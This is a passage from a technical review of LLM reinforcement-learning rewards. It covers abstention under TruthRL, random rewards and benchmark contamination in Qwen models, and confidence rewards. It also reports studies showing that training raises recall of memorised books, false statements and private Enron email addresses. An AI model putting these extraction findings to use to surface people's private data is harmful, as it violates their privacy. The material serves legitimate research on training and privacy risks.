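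Tan and colleagues show that rewards like RLCR's amount to averaging such tests over many targets. For RLCR, a target t has weight 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. The two approaches therefore reward the same ability, but TruthRL only requires the model to judge whether its confidence is above or below one threshold.

For the eight rollouts about Tanzania's capital, GRPO with the three-way reward gives Dodoma an advantage of +1.60, "I don't know" +0.44 and Dar es Salaam −0.73. With a majority-vote reward, "I don't know" got −1.29. The three-way reward favours abstention whenever a group contains more false answers than correct ones.

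The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average results on four sets of factual questions. The correctness reward here gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | False | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory, correctness reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
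| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, correctness reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered from memory, the correctness reward eliminated abstention. Correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and false ones by 10.2, so correct answers accounted for less than a third of the increase.

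Training with the three-way reward greatly reduced false answers, but it also reduced correct ones. With documents provided, accuracy was 7.8 points lower than under the correctness reward. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, training cut its false answers from 61.4% to 12.9% and its correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does.

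Wei and colleagues also took majority votes among samples from the untrained Llama model on one of the benchmarks. With more samples, the vote produced more correct answers, more abstentions and fewer false answers. They did not train a model on these votes, but a majority-vote reward would initially reinforce abstention on questions where "I don't know" won, as theory predicts when wrong guesses are scattered.

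## Whether gains come from memorised benchmark answers

Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks almost as much from random rewards as from rewards for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on public mathematics problems and tested it on MATH500, where it scored 49.4% before training. They repeated the run with five different rewards.

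| Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| About half, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The majority vote, the only confidence reward among the five, gained just 5.7 points more than random rewards and 3.0 points more than a run restricted to questions where the vote was wrong. A large gain from a confidence reward on this model and benchmark therefore doesn't show that confidence was a useful signal of correctness.

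Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse when trained with random and wrong-answer rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it helped the Qwen models but few of the others.

One possible explanation for the gains is that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test questions, and almost any training makes the model recall their answers. Shao and colleagues instead propose that training brings out useful behaviours, such as working through a problem in Python. Some of the gain may also come from an unsuitable prompt that lowered the model's score before training.

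### Random rewards and the starting score

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards raise the probability of each response as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in an update, upsets this balance. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved reliably, although some runs gained by chance.

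Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its correction is at least 17 times smaller than the main training term. Clipping could still affect the results, because the main term averages to zero under random rewards, whereas even a small bias can build up over hundreds of updates.

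Entropy also fell steadily in the runs that combined random rewards with clipping, so a random reward can act partly like a reward for low entropy. But entropy rose in the unclipped runs, and some of those still improved, so lower entropy can't be the only cause of the gains.

The measured gain also depends on the starting score, which can change with the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting before anyone credits the training with improving reasoning.

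### Completing problems from their opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked directly for contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of each benchmark problem. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

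The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after seeing its first 60%. The AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench problems are newer than the others.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US competition) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
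| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Llama-3.1-8B managed 2.4% and 1.0%.

Qwen's word-for-word completions are hard to explain unless the problems were in its pretraining data. The evidence that it memorised the answers is less direct, since a model that has reconstructed a question might then solve it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen learned the problems and their answers from web pages and code repositories that publish them together.

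Shao and colleagues' training results show a similar difference between old and new problems. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the effects of every reward other than correctness ranged from a 0.4-point drop to a 4.5-point gain. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

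### Arithmetic that the model cannot have seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They generated the problems after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have memorised them. For the training experiments, they used expressions that take five or ten steps to evaluate, with 700 training problems and 300 test problems at each length.

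Many answers have long decimal parts, such as 8586.00036544592, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be given. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer a and the true value b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer to the example above that was off by 0.2 would earn about 0.90.

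Only the accurate reward produced steady improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with it outperformed the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for matching a wrong majority answer gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly destroyed performance.

The experiment did not include a confidence reward. The closest reward it tested was the one for a wrong majority answer, but an ordinary majority vote also reinforces correct answers when they are the most common. The result also does not prove that contamination caused the gains on MATH500, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways other than contamination, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The accurate reward also gave partial credit for close answers,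 so it was more informative than an ordinary correctness reward.

### Looking for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall in the model's internal processing. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each adding to a running internal representation. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately and may store much of what the model has memorised.

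The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. As training on wrong answers progressed, the perplexity of MATH500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the question and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Perplexity is exp(−average log-probability), so Qwen became more confident in the answers, by the same measure of confidence that one version of EM-RL rewards.

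The researchers copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to find where this change took effect. They then measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying the MLP's activity recovered more accuracy than copying attention. Recovery stayed high through layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers conclude that layers 18–20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal. Recovery was also high in earlier layers, so this test alone doesn't single out layers 18–20, but a separate classifier distinguished the supposedly recalled answers best at layer 20.

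Restoring the trained model's original MLP weights in layers 18–20 reduced its accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH500 questions that the researchers considered leaked. The original model scored 78%, so the restoration removed 12 of the 20 points gained. Accuracy on comparison questions hardly changed, and it stayed at 70% on a selection from LiveMathBench. Turning down ten selected neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, while turning them up raised it by 4.4 points. Neither change had a consistent effect on clean problems.

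A more selective test covered 128 MATH500 problems that the model had answered correctly only after training. The classifier flagged 79 of them as likely recall. Reducing the activity of 50 neurons on those 79 problems made the model get 19 of them wrong again. The classifier flagged none of the 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

These interventions show that a small part of the network contributes to the gains on MATH500, but they don't show that it always does so by recalling memorised answers. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition would also include a question the model newly solved by writing better Python. The 78% score is also puzzling, because the model should have failed all of these questions before training. Different prompts or sampling settings may explain it.

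Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the benchmark's 272 problems in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test. Yan and colleagues chose the ten neurons partly by how strongly these favoured the correct answer, so amplifying them could help the model whether it had memorised the answer or worked it out.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues' rival explanation is that the gains come partly from the model writing code more often. Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH500 and then predicts the output, since it has no means of running the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.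 Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

Prompting alone had a similar effect. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was right 39.9% of the time when it used code and 61.5% when it did not. Problems on which it stopped using code accounted for 93.9% of its improvement. Training seems to have increased the use of whichever existing method worked better, even when the reward did not measure correctness reliably.

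But code use can't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved under the format reward, but it still gained as much on MATH500 under the wrong-answer reward as before.

The model can complete benchmark questions word for word, and it gains more on older benchmarks. Memorised questions explain both results better than a habit of using code does. The habit explains why a Python prompt helps, and why the model still answers correctly when the numbers in a familiar problem change. But the model tends to stop using code when the same problem is set in a different story, so the habit also seems to depend on familiar wording.

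The two explanations, memorised answers and a habit of writing Python without running it, overlap. Some of the solutions that Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute to memory contain Python code that was never run, so Qwen may have learned the problems and the habit from the same sources. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that random rewards favour memorised answers because these already have high probability. But a habit that appears in 65% of responses is also highly probable, so random rewards could strengthen it in the same way.

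### What contamination means for confidence rewards

Because models tend to be confident in memorised answers, a confidence reward can raise a benchmark score just by making recall more reliable. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark's questions but recalls them 60% of the time. It answers the other half by reasoning, with 40% accuracy, so its score is 50%. If training makes recall completely reliable and leaves reasoning unchanged, the score rises to 70%. On a new benchmark with no memorised answers, the model would still score 40% and give false answers as often as before.

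The invented gain of 20 points is about as large as the real gain from random rewards, so gains on MATH500 alone can't show that a confidence reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reasoning. TTRL and RENT mostly don't keep the training questions separate from the test questions, but doing so wouldn't remove this problem. Shao and colleagues kept them separate, and random rewards still produced large gains.

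### Gains on cleaner tests

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that confidence rewards can help without contamination. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles, including KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on stored knowledge. Neither model could complete the text of truncated problems from the Operation or Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, so verbatim memorisation is unlikely, although the models may have seen similar problems.

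The table gives accuracy before training and after training with four rewards. SynLogic is another set of logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before | Random | Majority vote | Low entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 56.4% | 67.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 16.3% | 27.2% | 79.6% |
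| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 37.7% | 38.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 87.2% | 88.8% |

Rewarding the majority vote and rewarding low entropy both improved Qwen and Llama on Operation, and contamination can't easily explain those gains. But random rewards helped there too. The majority vote scored 2.8 points higher than random rewards with Qwen and 2.0 points lower with Llama, so its gains may come from general effects of training, such as better formatting. Rewarding low entropy scored higher than random rewards with both models, by 13.6 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama.

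Llama's results on MATH500 are stronger evidence that confidence itself was useful. Random rewards lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote raised it by 5.2 points and rewarding low entropy raised it by 5.8, close to the 6.1 points gained from rewarding correct answers. Contamination is a less likely explanation because the base version of the model could complete few MATH500 problems. However, Rahman and colleagues found no lasting benefit from majority voting with the Llama models they tested.

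Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not the benchmark is contaminated. They measure how good a model is by how often at least one of several sampled answers is correct. The failures on SynLogic, where only correctness rewards produced a large improvement, support this conclusion. Counterfactual is an exception, because the majority vote slightly lowered both models' scores even though the paper classifies both as strong on it.

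Chen, Li and colleagues also argue that contamination isn't necessary for gains, but their evidence is weaker. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with random rewards improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 before training became unstable. They acknowledge that both the base model and the teacher show signs of contamination on MATH500.

Their explanation is that stronger models lose less advantage when a random reward mislabels responses. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, their formula gives an expected loss of 12 × 4/16 = 3. A correctness reward would have given the 12 correct rollouts a total advantage of 3 before scaling, so random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average. The formula may help explain why stronger models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

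## Whether training brings out memorised text, private data and false statements

Besides benchmark answers, a confidence reward might bring out passages of books, people's email addresses and a model's own false statements, because it rewards nearly the same quantity researchers use to detect memorised text.

### High probability as a sign of memorisation

A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. It relies on models assigning higher probability to text they were trained on than to new text. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Carlini and colleagues (2021) among the studies that use loss or perplexity for this. Both measures depend on the average log-probability, which one version of EM-RL rewards. If one passage averages −0.1 per token and another −3, a membership test would flag the first as probably training data, and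 this version of EM-RL would reward it more if the model had written both.

This overlap is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that confidence rewards increase memorisation. Some text is predictable without being stored, such as a list of numbers in order or a standard legal form. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), text that a model seems to have memorised after one exposure often follows a template or a frequent pattern. It also reports that membership tests barely beat guessing on the Pythia models, a family of open research models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) says this is because large models are trained on huge datasets for only a few passes, so any one text leaves a weak trace. A reward for probable text may therefore favour something other than memorised text, such as repetition, which is how EM-RL ended in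 He and colleagues' runs.

Recitation can also begin when a model is unsure. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found higher entropy in the five tokens just before a memorised passage than in the first five tokens of outputs that contained no such passage. Rewarding low entropy might therefore steer a model away from the states in which recitation starts, even if it favours recitation once it has begun.

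The closest experiment on pressure for confidence is *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026), which trained six older models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, on a mix of the ordinary loss and a sharpened one. The sharpened loss divides the model's raw token scores by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. The training data included 50 questions and answers from each of five benchmarks. As the sharpened loss got more weight, accuracy on those questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on 950 unseen questions stayed about the same. Replacing the ordinary loss entirely with the sharpened one raised accuracy on the training questions by about 21 percentage points for the largest model and 10 for the smallest.

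The sharpened loss adds pressure mostly on tokens that the model gets wrong, so this result is not direct evidence that pressure for confidence increases memorisation. Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the training text continues with the likelier token, the gradient raising that token's score is 0.27 under the ordinary loss and only 0.0005 under the sharpened loss. If the text continues with the other token, the gradients are 0.73 and 10. A confidence reward has no given text to match, so it would usually favour the likelier token in both cases. Zhang and Emami describe their objective as favouring predictions that are already confident, but this is true only where the likelier token's lead is very small.

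### Private addresses after training on harmless facts

Reinforcement learning can make private data easier to extract even when the training questions contain none. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with the Enron corpus, a set of emails from a US energy company that a federal regulator made public. They took names and email addresses from the message headers and discarded every address that a model could guess by applying a simple pattern to the person's name. They drew 200 targets from the rest. As decoys, they also invented 100 people with addresses that appear nowhere in the corpus.

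The researchers then trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO on 1,052 short factual questions, mostly about obscure subjects. A response earned 1 if it contained the correct answer, 0.1 if it contained other text, and 0 if it was empty. Before and after training, they asked each model for the targets' addresses, sampling up to ten responses per question, and separately asked it to list any Enron addresses it could.

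| Model | Share of targets recovered | Real addresses listed | Refusals when asked for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, this means 74 of the 200 addresses instead of 31. Its refusal rate didn't change, so a greater willingness to answer can't explain the increase. That explanation is harder to rule out for the two Qwen models, which refused less often after training.

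None of the models produced a decoy address at any stage. This rules out lucky guessing as the source of the recovered addresses. It doesn't show that the models had stopped inventing addresses, because an address invented for a fictional person would almost never match the researchers' decoy exactly.

Precision is the better measure of fabrication. Of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed freely, 82.0% were genuine before training and 82.2% after. Those percentages fit 50 out of 61 and then 83 out of 101, so the list would have contained about 11 false addresses before training and 18 after. Recall of stored data can therefore increase sharply while the hallucination rate stays the same, so measuring one is a poor guide to the other. Zhang and Mireshghallah report precision only for this model.

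The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers reported results from the stage of training at which recall was highest, which tends to make the increase look larger. They conclude that leakage grows with model size. The absolute increase was greater in larger models, but the three models also differ in family and training data. The number of addresses recovered from the smallest model rose from one to ten. The researchers used only 60 multiple-choice questions to check that the models kept their general ability.

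The Enron corpus is also an unusual source, since researchers have copied and used it for two decades. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that critics overstate the privacy threat from word-for-word recall of pretraining data, because text usually has to appear many times before it can be extracted. An address that appeared on one web page might not be extractable, however a developer trains the model.

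### Better recall of stored facts

The leak of addresses looks like a side effect of something developers want. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used a correctness reward to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't score by remembering the training answers.

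On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also rose on TriviaQA and PopQA, but hardly changed on SimpleQA, where the models began at about 4% to 5%. The accuracy figures don't separate false answers from abstentions, so some of the gain may have come with extra guessing, as it did with the correctness reward in the TruthRL experiments.

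The new answers seem to have been in the models already. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. Of the questions that greedy decoding got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6% to 13% of those with none. One or two samples from the trained model included a correct answer about as often as 16 or 32 from the original, but with 256 samples the original nearly matched the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise found better recall of facts that were frequent in the training data but that the model previously couldn't produce. For models that reason before answering, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers can improve how they search their stored knowledge.

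Measurements inside a model also suggest that training changes what the model expresses more than what it stores. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether a text was in a model's training data by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for reproducing it. Dai and colleagues applied this method and measured how much information about the text a simple classifier could find in the model's representations, and how much reached its predictions. The amount found in the representations hardly differed between text from the training data and other text. The amount reaching the predictions fell for both, but by up to 0.20 nats per token less for text from the training data.

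Majority voting recovers far fewer such facts than reinforcement learning does. When Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models, accuracy improved only slightly. They also trained separate models on questions of different difficulty, with the same number of questions at each level. The last column of the table shows the answer that a majority-vote reward would have favoured on the same questions, as inferred from the sample counts.

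| Correct answers among 128 samples | Share of the full gain | What a majority vote would favour |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or more | 31% | The right answer |
| 3 to 64 | 70% | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong |
| None | 83% | A false answer or an abstention |

The shares come from separate runs, so they don't add up to 100%. The most useful training questions were those the model almost never answered correctly. With a correctness reward, a single right answer among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. A majority vote would count the same rollout as a failure.

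### Books and training questions

Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can also bring out memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They drew 100 samples for each passage and marked every run of at least five words that matched the book.

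Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book by this measure, with no run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors.

The coverage figures combine 100 attempts per passage, so a single output covers much less. Most matches are also short. When the training and test authors differed, average coverage was about 49%, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 6% in runs of 50 or more. The legal concern comes from extreme cases, such as GPT-4o's output for *Coraline*, where runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

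Ordinary instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-405B reproduce less of this text but did not remove it from the model. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book, the instruction-tuned version between 10.5% and 24.5%, and the version fine-tuned on Murakami between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf brought out about as much memorised text as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels, but machine-written stories brought out very little. Liu and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning text must overlap with the pretraining data to have this effect. Confidence-driven self-training also uses machine-written text, so a model trained on its own solutions to algebra problems is probably closer to the case of the machine-written stories than to that of Murakami's novels, unless its solutions are themselves memorised.

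Models can also memorise the questions used in reinforcement learning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on public questions, giving it only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model wrote questions, reasoned and answered them, and some of the questions matched training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability of some training questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the researchers, because PPO rewards responses and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions.

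The rise in probability may not be specific to those questions. Barbero and colleagues measured it on the training set, but a model that has learned to produce mathematics after this formatting would also give higher probability to unseen mathematics questions. Dai and colleagues compared questions in the training set with similar ones outside it, which can distinguish a general rise from one specific to the training questions. They found that training with a correctness reward changed the model's behaviour on the training questions without a matching increase in likelihood-based signs that those questions were in the training set. A low score on a likelihood test therefore doesn't show that training had no effect on the model.

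### False statements from a model's own reasoning

A model can also memorise a statement that appears in no document. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied false statements in responses whose final answers were correct. In their example, a model is asked for the highest mountain. It reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers "Mount Everest". A correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so it reinforces the whole response, including the false statement that Everest is in Arizona.

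The researchers trained six Qwen and OLMo models with GRPO on questions from TriviaQA and QuALITY, using eight rollouts per question. The QuALITY questions are about stories and articles, which the models first had to learn through further pretraining. For each question with both right and wrong rollouts, the researchers took one right rollout and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in it by checking it against the story or the web. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one option and three plausible alternatives.

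They put these questions to the model at eight points in training. The memorisation score of a falsehood h is

m(h) = (average recall of h after the update) − (recall of h just before the update)

where recall is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. For comparison, they scored false statements from the models' responses to 1,000 questions outside the training set.

| Average over six models | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
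|---|---|---|
| False statements in rewarded responses | +5.66 points | +4.01 points |
| False statements on questions outside training | +0.47 points | −0.13 points |

Over both datasets, the averages are 4.83 and 0.17 points. After training, the models picked about five more of every 100 falsehoods in rewarded responses than before. The effect appeared in all six models and persisted through a second pass over the data. Such falsehoods were common. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 27% to 55% of the sentences in correct responses contained one. Accuracy on new questions still rose by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA over two passes, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

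On TriviaQA, the models memorised false statements they went on to correct about as strongly as those they did not correct, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. This is what one would expect if the update reinforces the whole response, including the false sentence before the correction.

Memorisation was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's advantages are responsible. A correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but only +0.38 if seven are correct. A falsehood in a correct rollout is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly on the hard question as on the easy one. Correct recall also improved most on hard questions in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so dropping those questions to avoid memorised falsehoods could lose much of the benefit.

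The researchers also replaced one of the wrong alternatives with "None of the above". After training on the falsehood, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. On QuALITY, adding a KL penalty lowered the memorisation score by only 0.52 points. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, which is common but weak. A stronger penalty might lower the score further, but the models might also learn less.

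#### What the multiple-choice score measures

A model may pick a false statement from a list of options without being likely to volunteer it. On QuALITY, the models already picked their own falsehood 61% to 80% of the time before the update. None of the QuALITY questions that the researchers checked included the true answer among the options, and often no true answer existed because the model had invented an event that isn't in the story. The model had to choose one of several false statements or guess, and its own was naturally the most familiar. The score is therefore useful only for tracking change, which is how Atmakuru and Goyal use it.

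The log-probability of the falsehoods given the original question, a measure that doesn't depend on the options, also rose sharply after the update and stayed up. Falsehoods on questions outside training showed no comparable rise. On TriviaQA, the true answer happened to be among the options in 39 of 200 inspected questions. The models chose it 27 times at first and 15 times after one pass of training, while their choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. In this small sample, false statements were displacing true ones.

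The comparison with outside questions leaves the role of the reward less certain than the headline figures suggest, because the models received no reward for those questions and also never trained on them. A comparison with falsehoods from unrewarded responses to the training questions would have separated the effect of reward from the effect of training on the subject.

### What carries over to a confidence reward

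The two main studies, one on private addresses and the other on falsehoods that models generate themselves, both used correctness rewards. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no extraction or membership test on a model trained with a confidence reward. Any conclusion about such models therefore has to start from what the two kinds of reward have in common.

The result on self-made falsehoods applies most directly. A majority-vote reward, like a correctness reward, depends only on the final answer but reinforces everything else in the response too. When the majority answer is right, each rollout gets the same score from both rewards, so the update is the same. False statements in those responses should therefore become as memorable as they do under a correctness reward.

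On hard questions, the majority vote should do worse. Suppose that of eight rollouts, one is right, two give the same wrong answer and the other five each give a different wrong answer. A correctness reward gives the two matching rollouts an advantage of −0.38 each, which makes them less likely, but a majority-vote reward gives them +1.73. The model then learns the wrong answer along with any false statements used to support it, such as an invented date or quotation.

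How strongly a model memorises a single false statement may depend on the batch size. Atmakuru and Goyal used batches of eight. Wilson and colleagues found that one problem hardly affects the update in much larger batches, so a model trained that way should memorise a single false statement less strongly, unless training returns to the same question many times.

The effects of rewards that score every token are harder to predict. Self-certainty and low-entropy rewards would score a hesitant falsehood lower than a fluent one, so they might discourage some of the guesses that a correctness reward lets through. Scoring confidence claim by claim did reduce false claims in several of the factuality experiments. But self-certainty and low-entropy rewards would also score a fluent falsehood higher than a hesitant truth. They also discourage words such as "wait", which often introduce a correction,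 so a model might retract fewer of its false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that this change would make little difference to what the model memorises, but readers would see more uncorrected errors.

The argument is weaker for private data. Mathematics rollouts seldom contain addresses, but this isn't enough protection, because Zhang and Mireshghallah found that recall of addresses rose after training on unrelated questions. However, their training rewarded recall of obscure facts, which may have made the models better at recall in general. A confidence reward would give a model this practice if it were applied to factual questions rather than mathematics, but it would favour facts that the model already recalls easily. When Yang and colleagues trained models on such facts alone, they got 31% of the full gain. That run is close to a test of majority voting under ideal conditions,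 since a vote would nearly always have picked the right answer.

Sharpening could make some private data harder to extract. An address with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten. If training cuts that 5% to 1%, the chance in ten samples falls to about 10%. An address that already appears in 60% of samples, however, would become nearly certain to appear at the first request. Someone who sampled many times would then recover fewer addresses, while an ordinary user would be more likely to see one that the model had strongly memorised. This prediction assumes that sharpening on the training questions also affects requests for addresses, which nobody has tested. Sharpening could also affect refusals. Qwen3-8B already refused more than 80% of these requests, so a confidence reward might make such a model refuse more often rather than leak more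 addresses.
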